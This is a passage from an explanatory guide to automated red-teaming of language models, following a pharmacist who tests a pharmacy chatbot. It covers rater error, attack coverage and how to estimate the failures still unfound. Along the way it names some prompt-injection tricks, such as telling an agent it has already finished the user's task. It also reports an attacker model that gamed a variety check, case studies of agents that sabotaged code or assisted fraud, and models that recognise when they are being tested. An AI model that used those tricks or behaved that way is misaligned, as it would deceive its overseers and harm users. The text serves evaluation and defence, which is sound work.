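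Scale's results suggest why a rater's error rate depends on the model being tested. The rater recorded violations on under 1% of prompts for the two best models, so it can hardly have flagged more than 1% of their safe replies by mistake. Plain refusals are easy to recognise, but the same rater might make far more mistakes with a model that gives long, partly helpful answers. If the pharmacy replaces the model behind its chatbot, the pharmacist should label a fresh sample before comparing the old failure rate with the new one.

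### How language-model raters compare with people

Two checks of automated raters found almost the same agreement with people but opposite kinds of error. Timm and colleagues had five members of their red team label 600 responses to requests about weapons and cyberattacks. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making models that process speech safer, reports a check of 500 responses by annotators who could not see the rater's verdict or which model had produced the response. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if raters with these error rates scored the pharmacist's 1,000 conversations:

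| | Timm and colleagues | *SARSteer* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 2.3% | 13.7% |
| Harmful responses missed | 23.6% | 1.6% |
| Pharmacy conversations flagged | 38 | 154 |
| Real failures among them | 15 | 20 |

The rater in *SARSteer* tended to flag safe responses because of their topic. In the FAR.AI test, misses were most common in biology, at 33%, and least common in cybersecurity, at 11.4%. A pharmacist would waste hours on false alarms with the first rater and miss a quarter of the failures with the second. She could not tell from an agreement rate of "about 90%" which problem to expect.

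Newer rater models do not obviously agree with people more often. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations that include images, used Claude Opus 5.5 as its rater, and the model's safety verdicts matched people's in 269 of 300 randomly chosen cases (89.7%). Researchers calculated that figure after inspecting each disagreement. Timm and colleagues also re-examined disagreements, but their annotators relabelled them blind. Rechecking disagreements alone can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody checks the cases in which the person and the rater made the same mistake.

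*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automated raters. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods and had people label 6,642 responses that an automated rater had flagged as harmful. The people judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) The researchers then tested four other raters on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. These raters were right 57% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

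These cases were difficult, however, because the selection left out every response that the first rater had passed, including the plain refusals that most raters would get right. The four raters were also specialised classifiers from 2024. The result suggests that automated raters are weakest on conversations that look like failures, which is where the pharmacist needs them most, but it does not mean that a current rater performs at chance over a whole run.

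In mental health, the results depend heavily on how the test is set up. Bentley and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but can handle more than two raters. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the language model and the clinicians' consensus. The clinicians had trained together on the same form the model used, and they worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. This is good evidence that a model can apply a detailed form consistently, though researchers outside the company have yet to confirm it.

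Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, used Petri to simulate users with conditions such as depression and psychosis. They collected 488 ratings of single exchanges from 27 clinicians. The correlation between a clinician and the automated rater was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. They conclude that the rater is at least as reliable as another clinician. By this measure it is, but clinicians agreed so little with each other that this is a low standard, and a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

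*aipsy-judge* (2026) concludes the opposite, that none of three frontier models was reliable enough to grade the safety of mental-health conversations. It leaves the comparison with a panel of human raters to another study, so its conclusion rests on less human evidence than the other two. To bring ARES's rater closer to experts' judgement, Clarke suggests calibrating it with "golden" labels, examples for which experts have settled the correct answer. The pharmacist would need to do the same for her own subject, since none of these studies shows how well a rater recognises bad advice about doses.

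### A loop that selects the rater's mistakes

False alarms do more damage when the orchestrator returns high-scoring probes to the generator. In the pharmacist's run, 49 of the 67 flagged conversations (73%) contain no failure. If the orchestrator returned the probes from all 67, the generator would learn mostly from the rater's mistakes.

Suppose the rater wrongly flags 40% of the conversations in which the chatbot correctly repeats the dose on a prescription. Five of the 40 conversations in the first round are of this kind, and the rater flags two of them. The generator then imitates the probes that opened those two, and by the fourth round 20 of the 40 conversations are of this kind and the rater flags eight. The apparent failure rate has risen from 5% to 20%, although the chatbot has not failed in any of these conversations. The rater's specificity has also fallen because the mix of conversations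 has changed, so a calibration from the first round would be wrong.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect even without a loop. With a specificity of 0.95 and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is 40% among ten harmless replies and 92% among 50. An attack that tries many variations and counts any flag as a success will therefore appear to work on almost every request. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one such method made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the automated rater, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed. They also tracked several attacks over time and found no consistent rise in how harmful people considered the responses.

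That adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add the failures that the rater missed. For the pharmacist, multiplying 6.7% by 18/67 gives 1.8%, which leaves out the two failures that the rater passed. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps if the rater's errors are independent, but less if the rater misjudges the same kind of response every time.

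Adding more raters may not solve the problem either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, some requests produced near-unanimous verdicts that disagreed with the human labels. On responses that all the other raters had got wrong, the remaining rater's accuracy fell well below chance, to as little as 17%. Weilnhammer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between two raters from different companies as evidence that their scores are valid. The correlation shows that the scores depend little on the choice of rater, but both raters could still be wrong about the same conversations.

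Training an attacker on a rater's verdicts strengthens the selection. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write attacks and rewarded it when another language model judged that an attack had worked. On goals used in training, the success rate rose from 34% to 85%, as scored by a larger language model using the same criteria. On new goals, scored by separate detection programs, it rose only from 21% to 29%. Some of the gap must come from the new goals being unfamiliar or harder, and the detection programs also make mistakes. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 85% came from the attacker learning to write attacks that the rater counts as successes but that don't work.

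Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant cases in which the attacker exploited its reward, which they attribute to the variety of goals and criteria. In earlier trials with one goal and one fixed detector, the attacks were simpler and exploitation was more common. The pharmacist could adopt a simple precaution from this work by using one rater to guide the loop and another to report the results.

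When one model both attacks and rates, as in Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout, its blind spots affect both jobs, so fewer failures are reported and the target looks safer than it is. The model may also score a conversation highly because the attack fits the model's own standard for success. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker started from Qwen3-8B, and the rater was either Qwen3-8B or the target model, which rated its own replies. Training generally worked better when the target was the rater, but some targets were larger than Qwen3-8B, so they may simply have been better raters.

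Weilnhammer and colleagues tested for a related bias. In their main experiment, Anthropic models played the users and scored the replies, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the safest average score, 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour. When OpenAI's GPT-5 took over both roles, Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that GPT-5, the next safest target, had received in the main experiment. The researchers' conclusion that this rules out favouritism is too strong, because they retested only Sonnet 4.5, and a fair ranking would require retesting GPT-5 and the other targets in the same way. Because both roles changed at once, it is also unclear whether GPT-5 pressed harder as the user or scored more strictly.

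### When annotators disagree

Sensitivity and specificity measure a rater against human labels, and the standard correction treats those labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for resolving their disagreements. In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues treated disagreement as information about the conversation and designed a procedure to use it.

The researchers matched annotators to the subject. Medical professionals rated conversations about medicine, fact-checkers rated those about public affairs, and members of the targeted group rated attempts to produce hate speech or stereotypes. For comparison, annotators from outside the group also rated some of these attempts. Annotators from the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The figure for outside annotators is 39% in the paper's table but 30% in its text.

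The table's 39% for outsiders is also puzzling, because the same table gives them a rate of 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, and a combined rate should lie between its parts. If the combined rate is really about 41%, the gap is four percentage points instead of the fifteen in the text. The gap is clearer for hate speech (50% against 41% for outsiders) than for stereotypes (44% against 41%), where it could easily be chance. Some of the gap may also come from differences between conversations, since only 17% of them had annotators of both kinds.

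In their written reasons, annotators who belonged to a targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Annotators outside the group more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, and they were more willing to accept a refusal or disclaimer as enough. A majority vote would hide these differences, and a rater calibrated only on outsiders' labels would learn to pass some of the indirect references that group members object to.

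Across all of STAR's rules, alpha was 0.50, which is moderate agreement. Bentley and colleagues took 0.70 as their minimum for reliable ratings. Some of the disagreement in STAR arose because the instructions didn't make clear whether a stereotype in a fictional story broke the rule, or whether the model was to blame if the attacker had tricked it. Pharmacists reviewing a chatbot would face similar questions. If the chatbot repeats the printed leaflet's advice to skip a missed tablet, one pharmacist may see ordinary information and another a change of dose. A clearer rule can settle that case, but it won't remove disagreements that come from reviewers' different experience.

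In STAR, two annotators rate each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and explain their ratings. If their ratings differ by at least two points, an arbitrator reads the conversation and both explanations, then gives a third rating and explains it. The researchers keep all three ratings. They found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side, and often identified the term the annotators had interpreted differently, such as "promoting" hate.

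However, two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts without triggering arbitration, because "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one point apart. The pharmacist could send these conversations to a third colleague as well. She would then have a decision for each conversation and a record of which parts of her rule cause trouble.

### Which conversations people should read

A reviewer who reads only flagged conversations can count the first rater's false alarms but not the failures it missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* limited review to flagged conversations because most attacks fail and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. Its data therefore can't show how often the first rater passed a harmful response.

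The pharmacist can read all 67 flagged conversations and a random sample of the 933 that the rater passed. At three minutes each, the flagged conversations and a sample of 100 would take a little over eight hours. Since only two of the 933 are failures, she has about a 20% chance of finding at least one. If she finds none, she still can't conclude that the rater misses few failures, because finding no failures in a sample of 100 is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 26 among the 933. If there were 26, the rater would have caught only 18 of 44 failures, a sensitivity of 41%.

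She is more likely to find a missed failure if she reads more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. She should still read some with very low scores, because a rater that fails to recognize a kind of failure may give it the lowest score. The sample should also include every language and user type, since a rater that works well in English may miss bad advice in Polish.

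A reviewer who samples flagged and passed conversations at different rates needs to weight them when estimating the rater's accuracy. Suppose the rater flagged 67 conversations and passed 933, and she labels 50 from each group. If she calculated the rater's sensitivity and specificity directly from those 100 labels, she would get 99% and 58% on average, although the true values are 90% and 95%. Her sample contains three-quarters of the flagged conversations but only about one in 19 of the others. To correct for this, she has to count each flagged conversation as 67/50 and each passed one as 933/50.

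Timm and colleagues' figures probably have this bias. For the two models that failed often, they drew 400 responses, half of which the automated raters had marked as successes and half as failures, and calculated the error rates from the unweighted counts. If the raters passed most responses in the full test, the share of harmful responses they missed was probably higher than 23.6%. For two stronger models, they drew 200 responses at random, which avoids the problem but yields few harmful examples.

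Reviewers should label their sample without seeing the rater's score, as the annotators in *SARSteer* did, because a high score can lead a tired reader to judge an ambiguous reply dangerous. After labelling, the pharmacist can read the scores and explanations to find out why the rater went wrong. She can then use her labelled conversations as a golden set for testing new versions of the rater, as long as she adds new examples when the chatbot or the probes change.

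## How much of a risk area a run has covered

When the pharmacist reports on a run, the chain's managers will want to know how much of the risk it covered. Coverage can mean at least four things:

| Quantity | How to compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cells tried | Cells with at least one probe, divided by cells planned | Risks outside the grid and differences within a cell |
| Variety of probes | Average distance in meaning between probes, or a count of clusters | Whether the probes cause different failures |
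| Variety of failures found | Number of types among the confirmed failures | Types that nobody has found |
| Share of failures found | Types found, divided by an estimate of all types | Types that this way of testing could never reach |

One run can do well on the first two and badly on the others. Suppose the pharmacist tries all 360 of her cells, wording each probe differently, and confirms 12 failures. If the chatbot told all 12 patients to double up after a missed tablet, she has found only one type of failure, and she doesn't know whether the chatbot has two types or 50.

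### Cells tried

The number of cells tried is easy to count, but people can easily overrate it as a measure of coverage. A program can mark a cell as tried even if the probe did not follow all of its instructions, as when some of AART's probes were not in the requested format, or if the simulated patient gave up after the first refusal.

A single conversation is also weak evidence about a cell, so it helps to require a minimum number per cell. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a similar measure for machine learning systems in general, based on how much of a system's use falls in situations with too few observations or none. With 160 conversations, the pharmacist could try only 32 of her 360 cells (9%) five times each. She could also weight each cell by how often patients ask that kind of question, because a gap in coverage of missed doses affects more people than a gap in coverage of packets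 lost abroad.

### Variety of probes

To compare probes by meaning, researchers use text embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The distance between two lists a and b is

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. The distance is 0 when the lists point the same way and about 1 when they are unrelated. Averaging it over many pairs of probes gives one figure for a run.

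But embeddings also reflect style and format. In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured collections of harmful prompts whose variety they already knew. Collections that put many topics into one template had average embedding distances of 0.21 to 0.27. Two collections that each kept to a single topic but used many templates scored about 0.5, so they appeared roughly twice as varied.

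Ding and colleagues ranked the collections correctly using embeddings from LLaMA Guard, a model trained to classify harmful content. The distances were 0.11 to 0.15 for collections with many topics and 0.03 to 0.05 for those with one. Two other safety models did not separate the collections reliably, and one of them ranked a single-topic collection above every collection with many topics in one template. The pharmacist should therefore test an embedding model on probes she has already sorted by hand before she trusts its distances.

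Counts of clusters have a similar weakness. Some clustering programs divide any collection into as many groups as the user requests, so 20 clusters may not represent 20 subjects. Other programs calculate the number of clusters, but the result depends on how close two probes must be to count as neighbours. It is more informative to measure how evenly the probes are spread over the clusters, as in the comparison of STAR with earlier datasets. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports average distance and the Vendi score, which does not use clusters. The Vendi score converts all the similarities between texts into an effective number of different texts, from 1 if they are identical up to the size of the collection if none resemble each other.

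Testers can also count the actions that the probes would make the target model take. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) did this for simulated agents that use tools such as email and a bank account. For each agent and risk category, its generator first lists six harmful outcomes, such as leaking a password. It then writes five tests for each outcome, reading its earlier tests for that outcome to avoid repeating them. For 16 agents with four risk categories each, this produced 1,920 tests. GPT-5 then identified the sequence of tool calls in each test.

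The paper reports a 2.5-fold gain in coverage for harmful outcomes and a 2-fold gain for sequences of tool calls. Each set of 30 tests contained 28.4 different tool-call sequences on average, compared with 15.6 when the model wrote all 30 independently in one step, which is a 1.8-fold gain. Most of this gain came from letting the generator read its earlier tests. Without this, the average was 18.3. The pharmacist could easily add the same instruction to her probe generator.

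An existing benchmark averaged 5.8 sequences, and SIRAJ's average was almost five times as high. Most of this difference came from size. When the researchers cut their own collection to 429 tests, the size of the benchmark, its average fell to 6.6. A larger sample nearly always contains more different items, so two runs are comparable only at equal sizes. These gains are also in the variety of the tests that SIRAJ wrote, and it measured how often attacks succeeded in a separate experiment.

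### Variety of failures found

Counting types of failure requires deciding when two failures are the same. Two recent tools do this for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page for an AI agent to read and follow. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) treats two successful attacks as one vulnerability if they cause the same harm, use the same method of manipulation and hide the text in the same place. Damianakis and Psounis use a published taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Their technique coverage is the share of these with at least one successful attack.

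Counting distinct vulnerabilities can lead to a different decision from the attack success rate. He and colleagues tested ASPIRE against agents with three defences. On one benchmark, a defence called PI-Guard lowered the success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while another, MELON, lowered it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities and PI-Guard 12.5%. A developer who looked only at success rates would choose PI-Guard, even though it left more ways to attack the agent.

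A count of types leaves out how the failures are distributed among them, so He and colleagues add two measures. If p₁ to p_K are the shares of failures in K categories, then

normalised entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

Simpson index = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²)

The Simpson index is the chance that two failures picked at random belong to different categories. Suppose the pharmacist has 40 failures and counts them by her five uses:

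| Failures in each use | Uses with a failure | Entropy | Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 32, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 20, 20, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The two measures rank the last two runs differently because entropy rises more when a run reaches rare categories, whereas the Simpson index mainly reflects whether one category dominates. In ASPIRE's tests, the choice of attacking model had little effect on the variety of methods but a large effect on the variety of harms. Entropy for harms was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.59 with a smaller Gemini model, which kept causing the same few kinds of harm.

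### Thousands of copies of one attack

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, Help Net Security, 20 November 2026) describes an experiment on how useful a large collection of attacks is. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

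The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and attacked both versions with three methods that neither had been trained on. In the worst case, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks and the other version failed on 11. That gap alone could be due to chance, and simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 tasks. But the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

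The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task, it tends to reuse the trick everywhere. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these checks compare wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

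The evidence that repetition caused the difference is indirect, because both collections became repetitive early on and may have differed in other ways. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result that supports repetition as the cause. When other researchers added automatically generated attacks that clustered on two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

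PIPETTE, a new system in the Waterloo project, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking model an extra reward for a technique it has not used before. Agents trained with PIPETTE resisted almost all ready-made attacks, but persistent attackers still broke up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so the improvement can't all be credited to more varied attacks.

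### Following high scores or exploring

A loop that returns high-scoring probes to the generator exploits what it has already found. The alternative is to explore, and each probe can do only one of the two. Exploring often lowers the success rate, because many untried cells contain no failure. ASPIRE has a separate agent for each job, and He and colleagues also ran it with only one of them:

| Agents at work | Attack success rate | Distinct vulnerabilities |
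|---|---|---|
| Exploiting only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Of the agents in the first two rows, the one with the higher success rate found less than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. Using both agents gave the best result on each measure, but each could propose up to eight tests per round, so the pair may have run more tests than either did alone.

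Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, make coverage part of the search objective. Their program looks for the set of prompts with the highest total vulnerability score, but the set must also reach a minimum diversity and a minimum coverage of k risk categories:

coverage = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k) / k

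Here c₁ is 1 if at least one prompt scores above the threshold in the first category and 0 otherwise, and the other terms are defined the same way for their categories. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the program found 47 validated vulnerabilities across all six categories, while an older automated method found 23 with the same number of queries. Without the coverage condition, the search skipped whole categories, and without the diversity condition, it kept reusing a few templates.

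By this definition, six findings are enough for full coverage if each is in a different category. The definition also assumes that the target model fails in every category. If the model has no failure in one of them, the search can reach full coverage only through a false alarm, so it is rewarded for finding the rater's mistakes.

AutoPI explores on a fixed schedule instead. For each task, it writes one injection for every sub-technique in its taxonomy, then rewrites each failed injection up to three times using a judge model's diagnosis. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, it succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques, while no rival tool exceeded 65%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, it covered 25% to 400% more classes than its rivals. Since there are only six classes, that means AutoPI covered five and the others covered between one and four.

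The same taxonomy supplies AutoPI's attacks and measures its coverage, which could favour AutoPI. Damianakis and Psounis therefore labelled every tool's successes from the text alone, ignoring which technique the tool was meant to use. They also compared the tools at an equal number of successes. AutoPI stops at its first success on a task to save money, so which techniques get credit depends partly on the order in which it tries them.

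RedTopic includes variety in the reward for its attacking model. It takes the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), of a harm score, a, and a topic variety score, b. An attack with 0.9 for harm and 0.1 for variety gets 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both gets 0.5. An ordinary average would give both attacks 0.5, so the attacking model could make up for repetition with more harmful answers.

The pharmacist can get some of these benefits without a new algorithm, most simply by setting a quota. For example, she could allow at most 10 of the 40 probes in a round to concern missed doses, rather than letting them take up 30. A quota for every cell also uses probes where the chatbot is plainly safe, so she might reduce it for cells that show no failures over several rounds.

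She can also restart the generator with only the guidance topic in its instructions, which removes the earlier probes it was imitating. But the same model given the same topic is likely to start with much the same questions, so she could change the wording or the model as well.

The third remedy is to redirect the generator between rounds. After reading a few failures from round two, she could tell it that it has tested missed tablets enough and should now play patients who take medicines from two different doctors. The generator might never have tried such patients if guided by the scores alone. But her redirection, like her first instructions, can only point it to situations she thinks of.

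How she divides her probes between exploration and exploiting known weaknesses depends on the purpose of the test. Early on, she might give half of every round to exploration. If the chain has already decided to fix the advice on missed tablets and wants to know how far the problem extends, she would do better to use her 40 probes to exploit that weakness.

### Estimating the failures still to find

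Ecologists face a similar problem when they use the insects they have caught to estimate how many species live in a forest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and looks for crashes.

The simplest method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War:

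chance that the next failure is a new type ≈ types seen once / failures observed

Suppose a much larger run produces 400 confirmed failures, and 30 of them are the only examples of their type. About 30/400 = 7.5% of further failures would then be of new types. Each of those 30 would have been new if it had come last, and if the order of the failures is arbitrary, any of the 400 was equally likely to come last. The last failure therefore had a 7.5% chance of being of a new type, which is a reasonable estimate for the next one too.

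*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee from 2003 that, for 400 failures, the estimate is off by at most about 26 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That limit covers the worst case. If ten other types appeared twice, a common approximation gives a narrower range of about 4% to 11%.

Good–Turing estimates how many future failures will be new, which is different from the share of types that the pharmacist has found. For the share, Böhme uses a formula called Chao1:

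all types ≈ types seen + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

In these formulas, n is the number of failures, f₁ the number of types seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If the 400 failures fall into 60 types, with 30 seen once and 10 seen twice, the Chao1 estimate of the total is 60 + 45 = 105 types. The pharmacist would have found 57% of the types, although 92.5% of further failures would be of types she has already seen. The 45 missing types are rare, but one of them could be the most dangerous. Chao1 gives a lower limit on the number of types, so she may have found less than 57% of them.

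Both results depend on how she sorts the failures into types. If she treats each combination of medicine, dose and excuse as a separate type, almost every failure will be unique and the Good–Turing estimate will approach 100%. If she puts them all under one type, "advice to change a dose", the estimate will be zero.

Comparing two separate runs gives another estimate of the total number of types. Suppose one run finds 20 types, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The first run found 10 of the second run's 15 types, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all types, there are about 30. This works only if the runs are independent. Two runs with the same generator tend to find the same easy types, which makes the estimate too low.

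### Why a learning loop breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing argument assumes that every failure is an independent draw from the same source, but in a loop such as ARES's, later probes imitate earlier successes. Suppose the pharmacist's next 400 failures are all rewordings of common types about missed tablets. She still has 30 types seen once, now among 800 failures, so the estimate falls to 3.75% even though she has learnt nothing more about the rest of the risk area.

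When such a loop does reach a new area, it can find many new types at once. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias. It reports that estimators made for testing without feedback substantially underestimate the remaining risk when feedback guides the search. An engineer who relied on one might stop a test that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes new estimators for software testing that account for the bias.

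In an example from Böhme's earlier paper, the estimate was too low. After a day of testing an image-processing library, a fuzzer had found about 5,100 paths through the program. The Chao1 estimate implied that these were 97.9% of all the paths the fuzzer could find, or about 5,200 in total. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392. Böhme still found the estimators reasonably accurate across six programs, and they became more accurate as the fuzzer generated more inputs.

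The pharmacist can avoid adaptive bias by reserving some conversations whose probes come from the guidance topic alone and calculating the estimate only from those. At a failure rate of 2%, she would need 20,000 such conversations to collect 400 failures. The estimate would apply only to further probes written in the same way for the same version of the chatbot. Real patients ask a different mix of questions, and a new generator or language may reveal types of failure that the old sampling was very unlikely to reach.

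### When a run finds no failures

With no failures at all, there are no types to count, but the number of trials still limits how high the failure rate can be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent trials all pass, to 5% gives the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with a clean run at the usual 95% level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a chatbot that holds 10,000 conversations a day would fail about 30 times a day. The pharmacist would need 30,000 conversations without a failure to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

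The limit applies to the average failure rate over the probes she used. One clean conversation in each of her 360 cells puts that average below about 0.8%, but the chatbot could still fail 95% of the time in any particular cell. The limit is also higher when probes repeat each other. If 160 clean conversations consist of 20 questions in eight wordings each, and the chatbot treats all the wordings alike, the limit is about 14% instead of 2%. A rater that catches only 90% of failures raises the limit from 3/n to 3.3/n.

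None of this accounts for what a better attacker might find. He and colleagues tried three other attackers on the agents they tested with ASPIRE, including a general-purpose agent that could revise its own attacks. On one benchmark, all three had a success rate of 0.0% against an agent that ASPIRE broke in 37.8% of its tests. The comparison favours ASPIRE because it could also choose the user's request, while the others worked with fixed tasks. But a developer who had only the other three would have seen no sign on this benchmark that the agent could be broken. ASPIRE's success rate also fell to 0.0% when the researchers removed its map of how information moves through the agent.

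Even a capable attacker can miss much of what one technique could do. According to figures that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood the attacks in only 36%. The general search had evidently not made full use of that technique.

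The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme replies that testing can show their absence with a certain probability, but only for inputs the testing tool can generate. In 2022, Perez and colleagues likewise did not promise that their method would find every critical oversight. After 1,000 clean conversations, the pharmacist can give the chain a limit on how often this version of the chatbot fails with probes like hers. That limit doesn't cover photographs of pill packets, which she never sent, or patients who argue more skilfully than the simulated ones did.

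## What a finding says about risk in real use

Suppose a simulated patient who has missed a tablet argues with the chatbot for six messages and is finally told to take two tablets that evening. The rater gives the conversation a high score. Before the pharmacist can tell the chain that its customers are at risk, four things have to be true:

1. The chatbot really broke its rule.
2. A real patient could have had much the same conversation.
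3. The chatbot that patients use would answer as the tested copy did.
4. A patient who followed the advice could come to harm.

If each of the last three steps held for 70% of her confirmed failures, independently of the others, all three would hold for only 34%. Testing can also understate the risk, since a chatbot may behave better in a test than with patients.

A finding can be useful before anyone has checked every step. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. These case studies show that models can behave this way, which is reason enough to look for a fix, but they don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

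### Requests that were never harmful

A model that complies with a harmless request has not failed, even if the rater correctly reports that it complied. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of attack methods. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% had succeeded with no attack, and in some categories the figure was above 80%. One prompt asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

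The earlier comparison also reported that attacks got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to break OpenAI's ban on political activities more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category and found that answering only one of them would clearly break the policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The pharmacist should therefore read her probes as well as the replies, and check whether a full answer to each probe would break the rule.

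### Conversations that real users would have

None of the three red-teaming datasets that Weidinger and colleagues compared overlapped entirely with the conversations that real users had flagged. The paper's counts for its 20 clusters of similar conversations make it possible to say how far they overlapped. If a₁ to a₂₀ are the shares of one dataset in each cluster and b₁ to b₂₀ the shares of the flagged conversations, then

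overlap = min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂) + … + min(a₂₀, b₂₀)

An overlap of 100% would mean the two were spread over the clusters in the same way. The overlap is 45% for the DEF CON contest, 31% for STAR and 30% for Anthropic's crowdworkers. About 11 of DEF CON's 45 percentage points come from a cluster of refusals and questions about AI training. Ordinary advice and recommendations, which STAR largely missed, were even rarer in the other two datasets.

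We should expect some of this gap, because people flag answers they dislike, including failures to respond, while someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to complain. The comparison shows that the mix of failures in a red-teaming dataset is a poor guide to the mix in everyday use, but it doesn't show that red teams test for the wrong failures.

Interviews with practitioners suggest one reason why findings may not reflect risk in real use. Few of the red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* drew on user research when deciding which harms to look for, and testing often took place just before release. The 22 practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* tended to leave out the context, the type of interaction and the particular user when thinking about risk. Agents may make this worse, because a simulated patient's messages are a language model's prediction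 of what a patient would say, which may differ from what real patients say.

The pharmacist can compare her simulated patients with the chatbot's logs. Suppose the chatbot failed in 2% of her conversations, always at the fifth or sixth message, and only 5% of real patients send that many messages. If those patients argue the way the simulated ones did, the failure rate in use would be 0.1%, or ten failures a day for a chatbot that holds 10,000 conversations a day.

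Discounting a finding because ordinary users would rarely produce the same conversation makes sense for accidents, but not for deliberate misuse. A person who wants help with a biological attack can be as persistent as they like, so the risk depends on whether someone with that motive could produce the conversation.

### Models that recognise a test

Even when a probe is realistic, the target model may not behave as it would in real use if it detects the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product, and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. They then calculated the chance that a random test transcript would score higher than a random real one, which is 0.5 for a model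 that guesses.

The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. In a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues built on, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

These scores don't show that a chatbot would see through a simulated patient. Many of the tests were short questions with short answers, which look little like a real conversation. The researchers also asked the models directly, and they treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

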